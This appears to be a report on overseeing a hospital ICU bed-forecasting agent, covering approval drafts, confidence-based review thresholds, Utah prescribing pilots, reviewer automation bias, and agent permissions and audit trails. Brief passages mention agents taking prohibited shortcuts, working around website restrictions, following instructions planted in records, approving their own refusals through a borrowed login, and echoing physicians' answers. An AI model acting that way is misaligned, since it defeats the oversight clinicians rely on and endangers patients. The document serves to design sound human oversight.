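The agent could instead save the postponement as a draft. Until the manager signs it, the original booking stands and nobody contacts the patient. The hospital has to decide what happens to an unsigned draft. If it expires, the operation goes ahead and the unit may run out of beds, so the manager needs a deadline for signing that falls before the anaesthetic starts. A signature also can't correct bad data, because a manager who signs at 06:10 sees the same count of 22 as the agent.

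**Preconditions.** Immediately before saving the change, the harness can check that

- the booking belongs to the patient named in the draft, using two identifiers;
- the operation has not started, and nobody has changed the booking since the agent read it;
- the agent has retrieved the surgeon's latest note;
- a new census and forecast still show a shortage.

The last check would stop the postponement at 06:25 but not at 06:10, when the transfer is still missing from the record. For an action this serious, the hospital could also require a nurse to confirm the count by looking at the beds. The third check shows only that the agent opened the surgeon's note, not that it understood how urgent the operation was.

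The harness can limit the agent to one postponement per approval. If the agent miscounts and tries to postpone all three operations, two will still go ahead. The limit should also cover repeated requests, because the agent may resend a request if the connection fails just after the server saves the change. If each request has a unique number that stays the same when it is resent, the server can recognise the duplicate.

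Some of the actions involved in postponing an operation are much easier to undo than others. The agent could first mark the operation as at risk, which staff can reverse without consequences as long as the patient stays in the hospital and keeps fasting. Sending the patient home and giving the operating room to another team are hard to reverse, so they need the strictest checks. The drawback of waiting is that the patient may fast for another hour and still not have the operation.

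After the change, the harness should fetch the booking from the server and compare the patient, operation, date and status with the signed draft. The agent should write that it has postponed the operation only after this check passes. The check would catch a request that the server rejected and an action that exists only in the agent's note. It can't show that the patient received the message or that the ward stopped preparing for surgery, so someone has to confirm those directly.

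The hospital also needs a plan for undoing a postponement after the patient has left. Restoring the old booking would make the record false. The operating team would prepare for a patient who isn't there, and the next forecast would include an ICU bed for someone who won't need it that day. The correct entry is a new date, and a staff member has to call the patient to arrange it.

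## Choosing which outputs a person must review

If a manager has to approve everything the agent produces, the agent saves little time, and a manager who signs dozens of drafts a day may stop reading them. A hospital therefore needs a rule for which outputs a person reviews and whether the review happens before or after the agent acts. One approach uses the agent's own confidence to decide which outputs need review. In a test on old hospital records, one of the best agents handled 78% of cases alone under this approach, but about 18% of its answers in those cases were wrong.

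### Audits with four possible verdicts

The test cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of clinical audits, which check past care against a standard. Clinicians developed 25 audit scenarios, and the researchers applied them to patients in MIMIC-IV to make 750 cases.

In one scenario, an intensive care patient has had a CT scan, and the agent must decide whether acute kidney injury followed within two days. It has to find the patient's normal level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. It then finds the time of the scan, checks whether the patient was already on long-term dialysis, and applies the standard criteria to the creatinine readings taken after the scan.

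Each agent answers "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and states its confidence as a percentage. The last two answers count as correct when the question can't be decided from the record. Across 16 agents, accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and all of them gave the last two answers too rarely.

The reference verdicts came from several language models that judged each case independently. Clinicians checked only some of them, so some of the agents' apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference verdicts.

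### From a reliability target to a threshold

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses these audits to demonstrate READY, a method for deciding which of an agent's outputs need review. READY accepts a verdict if the agent's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person. Both papers come largely from the same team at the data company Scale AI.

1. They chose a reliability target, which is the share of final answers that must be right, whether the agent or a reviewer gave them. The main target was 76%.
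2. They ran each agent on all 750 cases and divided the cases at random into two halves of 375.
3. On the first half, they estimated the reliability of each possible threshold. Nobody actually reviewed the cases, so they assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.
4. They kept the thresholds with an estimated reliability of at least 81% and picked the cheapest. The extra five points allow for the fact that a threshold chosen because it did well on one sample will usually do a little worse on the next.
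5. They fixed that threshold and applied it to the second half. The rule qualified only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

Two formulas determine the choice:

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

cost per case = agent's cost + reviewer's cost × (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the reviewers' assumed accuracy. If every review costs the same, the cheapest threshold is the one that accepts the most cases, whatever that cost is. The cost does matter when a hospital compares two agents. Neither formula includes the harm done by a wrong answer, so the hospital has to account for it when it sets the target.

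With Claude Opus 5, the rule accepted 291 of the 375 cases in the second half, and 239 of those verdicts were right. The estimated reliability is therefore

0.776 × 0.821 + 0.224 × 0.9 = 0.839.

A sample of 291 leaves some uncertainty, and the lower bound on the accuracy of the accepted verdicts is 78.0%. Substituting this for 82.1% gives

0.776 × 0.780 + 0.224 × 0.9 = 0.807,

which is above 0.76, so the rule qualified.

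### How much the agents could handle alone

For each of three targets, the table shows the share of cases accepted without review and the share of those cases in which the verdict was wrong. The error rates follow from the published reliability figures.

| Model | 71% target | 76% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% accepted, 24% wrong | 78% accepted, 18% wrong | 62% accepted, 15% wrong |
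| GPT-5.5 | 98% accepted, 23% wrong | 79% accepted, 17% wrong | 62% accepted, 14% wrong |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% accepted, 19% wrong | 70% accepted, 16% wrong | 58% accepted, 13% wrong |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% accepted, 29% wrong (did not qualify) | 61% accepted, 22% wrong | 41% accepted, 20% wrong |

A higher threshold reduces errors among the accepted verdicts but gives reviewers more cases to check. Raising the target for Opus 5 from 76% to 80% would have added 58 cases. The verdicts were wrong in 18 of these, and reviewers would have confirmed the other 40.

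Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8% on the first half. But at the 76% target, a person had to review more of GPT-5.4's cases (39%) than Sonnet 5's (30%), because GPT-5.4's confidence was less accurate at predicting which answers were right.

The GLM-5.2 result shows why the second half of the cases matters. The rule accepted 89% of the model's verdicts, and its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target. But the lower bound was only 72.5%, so it failed.

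Even the agents that qualified were far from reliable, since a 76% target allows almost a quarter of the final answers to be wrong. That would be unacceptable for most decisions about patients. Newer models would probably do better, but under these assumptions no rule can exceed 90% accuracy unless the agent's accepted answers are more accurate than the reviewers'.

The results also depend on the assumed 90% reviewer accuracy. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered it to 80%, the average share of cases needing review across all agents and 31 targets rose from 53% to 76%. Real reviewers' accuracy might be below 80%, since the cases they receive are the hardest for the agent.

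A correct verdict can also come from a poor investigation. About 22% of the runs contained a serious procedural fault, such as a prohibited shortcut. Counting those runs as failures raised the share of Opus 5's cases needing review at the 76% target from 22% to 38%, and meant that a person had to review every case from two of the Gemini models.

### When confidence is a poor guide

The method works only if an agent's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. Suppose an agent is right 76% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. To reach an estimated reliability of 81%, it would have to send

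(0.81 − 0.76) / (0.90 − 0.76) = 36%

of its cases to reviewers. These would be a random selection in effect, and 24% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56), and it took only five different values. The only threshold that met the 76% target required a person to review every case. The highest AUROC of any agent was 0.71, so confidence was a fairly weak signal for all of them.

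A hospital can also use the verdict to decide what to review. Chatrath and colleagues tried sending every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person, along with any "yes" or "no" below the threshold. This required slightly less review on average (49% of cases instead of 53%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous" verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for "yes" and "no".

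A threshold can also stop working when the mix of patients changes. Across the 16 agents, "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time and "no" verdicts 66%, although average confidence was 89% for both. If a hospital's verdicts went from half "no" to four fifths "no", and each kind of verdict stayed as accurate as before, overall accuracy would fall from 76% to 70% while average confidence would hardly change.

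For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues limit their results to the kinds of cases and agent versions they tested. A hospital that uses such a rule should also have people review a random sample of the accepted cases, because otherwise nobody would notice a fall in accuracy.

### Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions

Utah uses the number of patients treated, instead of the AI's confidence, to decide how closely physicians must supervise an AI that prescribes acne treatments. The company Nolla Health began the pilot in October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

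- for the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the AI issues it;
- up to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes and a physician reviews the decision afterwards;
- after that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

The legal basis is the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), whose parties are that Utah office, the state's licensing division and the company. It relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and states that this does not endorse the technology. The company must follow the attached safety protocol, and all parties must sign any change to it, so the company cannot reduce the level of review on its own. The company's terms of service also cannot exclude liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

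Another Utah pilot relaxes physician review in stages, depending on the results so far. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before any output goes out, and they must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the output goes out, and must agree on more than 99%. They then check random samples every month.

Some physicians disagree that a good record justifies less review. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter objecting to an earlier pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians in that pilot check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment because the patient may have developed side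 effects or started a drug that interacts with the one being refilled. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In October, the state approved three more pilots, including the one for acne.

### What a run without errors shows

Suppose physicians find no errors in the first *n* prescriptions. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance is only 5%:

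*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 100 prescriptions without an error, the state could reasonably rule out an error rate of 5%, but not one of 2%. With one error among the 100, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%. The pilot that requires more than 98% agreement would pass with four disagreements in 250 requests, even though the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%.

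The formula assumes reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the bound after 100 cases is about 6% instead of 3%. It also assumes that later cases resemble the earlier ones and that the AI stays the same, so the count should start again after a major update to the model.

An error rate of up to 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would cause irritation or delay better treatment, and a physician who finds one can tell the patient to stop. But the weekly sample would find mistakes slowly. If the AI issued 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 20, a fault affecting 1% of prescriptions would show up in only about 18% of the weekly samples.

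A run of 500 good cases is weak evidence that an AI doesn't make rare, severe errors. If one case in 1,000 leads to serious harm, there is a 61% chance that 500 cases will include no serious harm. The same AI would seriously harm about ten of its next 10,000 patients.

READY's optional test for severe errors estimates the average harm in the worst cases. With 375 cases, the worst 1% is about four cases, too few for a useful estimate. Chatrath and colleagues advise reporting such a result as insufficient evidence instead of relaxing the limit on harm. A hospital can get better protection by restricting what the agent can do. In Utah, the short list of skin treatments rules out many of the most dangerous prescribing errors, however often the AI is wrong.

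### Which bed decisions need approval first

In the 24-bed unit, the agent's stated confidence would be a poor basis for choosing which outputs to review. When the agent wrongly counts 22 patients because nobody has entered the 05:40 transfer, nothing in the record gives it a reason to be less confident.

A better signal is how close the forecast is to the unit's capacity. If the agent forecasts 17 patients by evening, an error of two beds changes nothing, and the manager can use the forecast without checking it. If it forecasts 24, the same error could cancel an operation or leave a patient without a bed. READY can use this signal because the method only requires a signal that ranks cases by how likely the agent is to be wrong. The hospital would have to test the signal on its own past decisions.

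The type of review should also depend on whether staff can reverse the decision.

| Agent's output | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast well below capacity | Random sample afterwards | A small error would not change any decision |
| Forecast within two beds of capacity | A nurse confirms the count before anyone uses it | A small error could change the decision |
| Marking an operation as at risk | Random sample afterwards | Staff can remove the mark |
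| Postponing an operation | The manager approves first | The patient may eat or go home |
| Giving a patient the last bed | An ICU doctor approves first | The next emergency may have to wait |
| Refusing a transfer from another hospital | An ICU doctor approves first | The patient loses treatment time |

Suppose one of the two urgent admissions in the forecast is a patient with septic shock at a smaller hospital, which asks for a bed at 06:00. The agent uses the outdated count, calculates 22 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 25 and refuses. That afternoon, a doctor reviewing the day's refusals finds the late transfer entry and sees that the correct figure was 24, so there would have been a bed for the patient. By then the patient has spent ten hours in an emergency department or travelled to a hospital further away. The doctor can change the rule for the next request but cannot undo this patient's delay.

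The reviewing doctor may not learn that the refusal did harm, because the rest of the patient's record is at another hospital. Reviews after the fact will therefore tend to undercount harmful refusals, and a long run without a known error will look more reassuring than it should.

A single ICU also takes a long time to collect enough cases. If the unit receives two transfer requests a day and refuses a quarter of them, it will take 200 days to reach 100 refusals and almost three years to reach 500. The developer will probably have replaced the model by then. Counting acceptances as well would be faster but misleading. If 100 error-free decisions include only 25 refusals, the upper bound on the error rate for refusals is 11%.

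An ICU doctor should have to approve every refusal before it takes effect, including at night. If the doctor on call does not respond within a few minutes, the request should go to another doctor rather than be refused by default.

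## Can reviewers catch the agent's mistakes? ICU clinicians check 72 cases

Requiring an ICU doctor to approve every refused transfer protects patients only if the doctor notices when the agent is wrong. In the closest test with intensive care staff, from November 2026, three ICU clinicians predicted whether patients would die, then reviewed an agent's predictions for the same patients. In most of the cases the agent got wrong, at least two of the three had made the same mistake on their own. In other experiments, researchers gave doctors wrong AI advice, and some doctors gave up a correct answer to follow it.

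### An agent that logs every choice

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Decision2Care. Unlike most agents, it writes no text. Its model only assigns probabilities to options on a menu, and a controller, which is ordinary software, applies fixed rules to those probabilities. To predict death eight hours after a patient reaches the emergency department, it works as follows.

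1. The controller tells the model which disease the patient has and lists the records it can open, such as vital signs, single laboratory tests and scan reports.
2. The model gives each option a probability, and the controller opens the most probable one.
3. The controller adds the contents to what the model has already seen and asks again. From then on, the menu includes an option to stop.
4. The loop ends when the model chooses to stop, when no records are left, or after 20 rounds.
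5. The model divides its probability among death within 7 days, death on days 8–30, death on days 31–90, and survival. The first three add up to the 90-day risk.

The researchers can also ask for a prediction after each record. For one woman with a brain haemorrhage, who later died, the 30-day risk started at 0.55 and rose to 0.79 when the agent read her CT report. For a man with the same condition, who survived, it fell from 0.60 to 0.08 when the agent read that he was awake, oriented and obeying commands. The eight or nine records that the agent opened afterwards barely changed either prediction.

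The log records every question, the information the model had, the probabilities and the rule applied, so a reviewer can remove one record and rerun the decision. In a separate test of diagnosis, the agent was confident and wrong in four of 546 admissions, and Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single imaging report. In one case, the report described the patient's scan as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder. The agent adopted that diagnosis without ordering the blood test that might have pointed to pancreatitis, the recorded diagnosis. Removing the imaging report corrected the diagnosis in each of the other three cases, but not in this one. The log was useful here, but the researchers already knew which four cases to examine, and a reviewer on duty would not.

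### Shared mistakes

For the mortality review, the researchers chose 72 past cases covering eight conditions. They deliberately included many failures, so the agent's 90-day prediction was wrong in 33 cases (46%), compared with 26% of all eligible cases.

The clinicians first worked without seeing the agent's output. They had every record available at the eight-hour point, typically about 124 per patient, of which the agent had opened about half (median 54%). They predicted when the patient would die, if at all, and marked the records they considered essential. Then they saw which records the agent had opened and what it had predicted, and rated its work. They did not know the patient's outcome at either stage.

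In 20 of the 33 cases that the agent got wrong, at least two of the three clinicians had also been wrong, and in 10 of them all three had. Chance alone would produce much less overlap. The clinicians' published accuracy implies that they made 29, 20 and 31 wrong predictions in the 72 cases. If those errors had been independent, at least two clinicians would have been wrong in about 10 of the 33 cases, and all three in one or two.

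The same figures imply a limit on how many of the agent's mistakes a review could correct. The clinicians were wrong in at least 51% of their predictions for patients the agent got wrong, and in at most 26% for the others. Replacing the agent's 33 wrong predictions with one clinician's own would therefore have corrected at most 49% of them on average. A reviewer with the same overall accuracy, but whose errors were independent of the agent's, would have corrected 63%.

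Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Some patients with a 20% risk of death will die, and no reviewer could tell from the record which ones. A census is different because anyone can find the right answer at 06:00 by walking through the unit. Reviewers might therefore catch more of an agent's mistakes about beds, but only if they check something other than the record.

### Three reviewers, three standards

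The clinicians also disagreed about the quality of the agent's work.

| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Clinician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 90-day predictions that were wrong | 29 of 72 | 20 of 72 | 31 of 72 |
| Unsure of own 90-day prediction | 76% | 51% | 21% |
| Said the agent missed an essential record | 7% | 17% | 4% |
| Said the agent took an unnecessary step | 76% | 38% | 56% |
| Rated its prediction at least defensible | 93% | 69% | 90% |
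| Agreed with its predicted time of death or survival | 69% | 56% | 74% |

Clinician 2 made the fewest errors and judged the agent's predictions most strictly, while Clinician 3 was seldom unsure and made the most errors. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but a hospital that assigns reviews to whoever is on duty should expect the standard of review to vary between shifts.

Bao and colleagues did not report the ratings separately for right and wrong predictions, so we can't tell exactly how many mistakes the clinicians caught. But the totals show the minimum number they let through. The three clinicians made 216 reviews, 99 of them of wrong predictions, and rated only 34 predictions as less than defensible. Even if all 34 were wrong, the clinicians rated the prediction as at least defensible in 65 of the 99 reviews. They would not necessarily have approved those predictions,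 because the middle rating was "defensible, I would differ". But they must have agreed with a wrong prediction at least 26 times.

The clinicians reported a missing essential record in 20 reviews, so in at least 79 of the 99 reviews of wrong predictions, they thought the agent had opened every essential record. A thorough, sensible trail of opened records is therefore weak evidence that the agent's prediction is correct.

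All three clinicians co-authored the paper, and one was still in specialist training. They had no time limit, and no patient's care depended on their decisions. Predicting death is also a different task from allocating a bed, which requires comparing patients, counting nurses and judging who can wait. The study gives good reason to doubt that a reviewer is an independent check, but it does not measure how often reviewers catch mistakes in bed decisions.

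### When wrong advice replaces a right answer

Bao's clinicians decided before seeing the agent's prediction, but a manager who opens a draft postponement sees the agent's answer first. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, either by following wrong advice or by missing problems the system did not flag.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of them used, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3%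 for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the comparison group received error-free advice, this difference includes the lost benefit of correct advice as well as the harm caused by the errors.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then keep or change each answer after reading an AI's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

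When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer far more often if they thought a citation supported the AI (15 of 23 cases) than if they thought none did (2 of 25). This suggests that reviewers are more likely to miss an agent's wrong answer when it comes with a source, such as a link from "22 patients" to the query behind it. It doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because they judged the citations themselves, and someone already inclined to agree with the AI may read a source generously.

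Two pathology papers report very different rates at which AI advice led specialists into error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer 67 times, and 38 of those changes, about 7% of all assessments, were from right to wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. That rate is low largely because the AI was wrong only 120 times, so it doesn't measure how well pathologists catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they followed it into error about a tenth of the time.

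Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from 80% to 20%. Staff at a hospital with a good agent will face the same conditions, because they will see a long run of correct advice before the first serious error.

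Asking the AI to explain itself does not reliably help reviewers catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Doctors can also trust an AI too little. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, AI advice rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. With it, clinicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases, up from 37.2%. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the clinicians missed much of the possible benefit. A hospital that only warns its staff about automation bias may teach them to dismiss correct warnings from the AI.

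### Physicians review an ICU monitoring agent

An agent that monitors patients continuously gives its reviewers far more to check. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ICUGuardian, which reassesses each patient every hour and warns staff when someone may need treatment such as a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure. The researchers replayed 100 past ICU stays, hiding from the system everything recorded after each simulated hour. ICUGuardian anticipated 78.7% of 61 treatment starts, compared with 41.0% for a single agent using the same language model.

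Three ICU physicians then reviewed 46 of the agent's alerts. For each alert, they saw the time it was raised and the time treatment began, without knowing which was which. They considered the alert time appropriate in 82.6% of 138 assessments. The alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment.

This result is less impressive because of how the alerts were selected. All 46 were paired with a treatment the patient received, but 128 of the system's 271 treatment alerts were for a treatment the patient never received during the recorded stay. About two thirds of those 128 coincided with a relevant abnormality, so some were probably reasonable. The rest are the most likely false alarms, and the timing review could not show whether physicians would recognise them.

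The physicians also asked ICUGuardian 207 questions of their own. They rated 93.7% of the answers usable and raised safety concerns about 2.4%. But the share rated directly usable ranged from 18.9% to 78.9%, depending on the physician. Some of that range may be because they asked different questions, but an average rating from three physicians is still a poor guide to what another physician would accept.

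### Can a second AI do the review?

If human reviewers are slow and inconsistent, a hospital might use other agents to check the first agent's work. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines six systems in which agents take on medical roles, discuss a case and settle on an answer. A separate model checked 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure.

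In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 29%, the final answer relied on an agent's assigned role, such as senior specialist, instead of on evidence. This became more common, rising from 35% at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to 69% at the third. In 5% of cases, the group overruled a minority that was right. Many teams also scored lower than a single model when that model was strong.

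The true rates may be lower, because medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures they checked from the auditing model. The audit also tested group discussion, which is different from checking an order against the record. In Ghafouri's experiment, language models caught most faulty orders when they could see the data behind them. A second AI is therefore useful as an extra filter, but it is a poor replacement for a person at the bedside, because ten agents reading the same outdated bed table will all count 22 patients.

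### Making review harder to fool

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 American physicians that compared answering before and after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who saw the opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the trial cannot show whether answering first protects against wrong advice.

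It did show that a physician's answer can influence the AI's. The AI was told to analyse each case before considering the physician's input. Yet when it received the physician's answer along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI went first, its list matched a physician's that closely in only 3%. If a manager decides first, the harness should therefore hide that decision from the agent. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both judgements before either side sees the other's, but offers this only as a hypothesis.

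Hospitals could also plant test errors among the agent's drafts, as researchers do in experiments. This would measure what share of errors reviewers catch, though none of these studies tested whether it keeps them alert in routine work. A manager who finds 18 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Twenty tests are therefore enough to identify a manager who approves everything, but not to confirm that a manager is careful. The harness must block every planted draft from taking effect, even if the manager signs it.

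The evidence for displaying missing data is indirect. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, which suggests that showing them what data is missing could help. The display has to show the data the agent received, not just the records it opened. In eight of Bao's 72 cases, a formatting fault removed the numbers from laboratory results before they reached the agent, but a list of opened records would have looked complete. For the 24-bed unit, a useful screen would show when staff last entered a bed movement and which patients' monitors have stopped sending readings.

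Review also takes time. Bao's clinicians needed a median of 3.4 minutes to make their own prediction and 1.2 minutes to review the agent's, so one person doing nothing else could do both for about 13 cases an hour. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, specialists under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further off. Fewer alerts would help. ICUGuardian issued 271 treatment alerts, compared with 876 from the simpler agent. At those rates, a unit with 22 patients would get about 19 a day instead of 61, though the replayed stays contained more emergencies than usual. ICUGuardian achieved part of this reduction by suppressing repeated alerts, which caused one of its 13 missed treatments.

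At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposed another way to reduce the load, which is to show clinicians the AI's advice only when they are unsure. His team had found that AI assistance did not make 227 radiologists more accurate on average, because they gave it too little weight. The proposal depends on clinicians knowing when they might be wrong, but Clinician 3 in Bao's study was unsure of only 21% of predictions and got 43% wrong.

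For the third operation in the 24-bed unit, the best check would be a patient count that doesn't rely on the agent's data and is entered before the manager opens the draft postponement. A nurse would walk through the unit and count the patients who still need their beds, including anyone temporarily in the operating room. The nurse would enter 21 where the agent has 22, and the harness would hold the draft until someone traced the difference to the patient who left at 05:40.

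## Permissions and audit trails

The harness can hold a draft postponement until a nurse has counted the patients, but only if the agent has no other route into the scheduling system. A hospital can ensure this only for agents it knows about, and many hospitals don't know about all the agents they have.

### Tools that nobody approved

*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 72% of health industry leaders said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. The figure comes from a survey of 250 security and AI officials for Imprivata, which sells access control systems. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that the figure includes organisations that do this only "sometimes" and covers AI tools of every kind. It therefore doesn't show how many unapproved agents can open patient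 records. The survey also found agents in production at 28% of organisations, compared with 3% in the January survey of American hospital executives. Some of that gap may be growth, but the two surveys questioned different groups.

An AI tool can gain access to patient information without any hacking. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a well-documented case from September 2024, when an AI note-taker joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital. Nobody in the meeting had invited it. A physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier was still on the recurring invitation, and the note-taker joined through that physician's personal calendar. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. This report doesn't count a program that only records and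 emails as an agent, but an agent could gain access the same way and do more.

Staff also build tools themselves. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the vendor Paubox's survey of 151 healthcare leaders. Seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT or security staff knowing, although nearly nine in ten said that such staff always or usually review AI-written code that touches patient data. Both findings can be true because reviewers see only the code that someone submits. More than half also said AI-generated code had contributed to passwords or access keys being left inside programs, which gives anyone who copies such a program its access too.

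Vendors could also introduce agents. If a company adds one to scheduling software that the hospital approved years ago, the hospital may notice only if someone reads the update notes.

A hospital can search for unknown tools by listing every account and key that connected to the record in the past month and asking who is responsible for each one. This search would miss any agent that uses a clinician's login.

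### The borrowed login

Suppose an ICU doctor gives the bed-forecasting agent her password so that it can read the census. Her account can also open charts across the hospital, prescribe drugs and cancel orders, and now the agent can too. The record system grants permissions to accounts, so it can't let the doctor prescribe while blocking an agent that uses her account.

The log also becomes unreliable when an agent uses a doctor's account. If her account opened 22 charts at 06:00, an investigator can't tell whether she or the agent opened them. Approvals lose their value too. A hospital may require an ICU doctor to approve every refused transfer, but an agent logged in as that doctor can approve its own refusals, and the log will show the doctor's name beside each one. To stop the agent, the hospital would have to change the doctor's password, which could lock her out during a shift.

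Brinsa argues that a valid login proves who is acting but not what an agent may do. If the login is borrowed, it doesn't prove who is acting either.

### An identity of its own

A hospital can register the agent as a separate user and give it only the rights its task needs. The bed agent needs to read the ICU's Encounters, the operating list and the staff roster. Access to clinical notes is harder to decide on, because blocking them would protect patients' privacy, but the surgeon's note may be the only record of how urgent an operation is. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read notes only for patients on that day's operating list.

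Write access should be separate from read access and much narrower. The bed agent could be allowed only to create draft postponements, so that a booking changes only when the manager's account approves the draft. The server has to enforce this limit, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is not dependable. Text in a record, such as a referral letter, can act as an instruction to the agent. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had worked around restrictions on real websites.

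The agent's credentials should also expire quickly. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that an agent should be able to do a task only for a specified time. For the 06:00 forecast, 15 minutes would be enough, so someone who stole the credential at 07:00 couldn't use it. If the agent needs more time, the harness has to request a new credential and can repeat the census query before going on.

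One named person should be responsible for the agent, review its permissions and be the contact when something goes wrong. When that person leaves the hospital, the agent's access should end until someone else takes over. The Ontario note-taker gained access because nobody had removed a former employee from an invitation.

Staff also need to be able to stop the agent even if it doesn't follow instructions, which they can do by cancelling its credentials at the server. The hospital should then withdraw any unsigned drafts, check the bookings the agent changed that day and go back to its manual bed board. Staff should practise these steps, since those who have used an agent for a year may have forgotten how to manage without it.

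These controls limit the damage an agent can do, but an agent with permission to draft a postponement can still draft the wrong one. To find out why, the hospital needs an audit trail, which is a protected, time-stamped record of who or what read, changed or recommended something, and on what basis.

### What HIPAA requires

American hospitals already have to log activity in their electronic record systems under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of health information. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, requires audit controls, which "record and examine activity" in systems containing patient data. It also limits access to "persons or software programs" with access rights and requires a unique name or number for identifying each user. An agent with its own identity fits these requirements far better than one that shares a doctor's login.

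The audit requirement is a single sentence and lists no fields, so it gives a hospital no guidance on whether to save an agent's prompt or forecast. But it includes the word "examine", so a log that nobody checks does not meet it. An agent that ran every hour and made 27 tool calls per run, the average for a PhysicianBench task, would make 648 calls a day. Nobody will read all of those, so software would have to pick out the suspicious ones, such as a read of the chart of a patient who is neither in the ICU nor on the operating list, or a changed booking with no matching approval.

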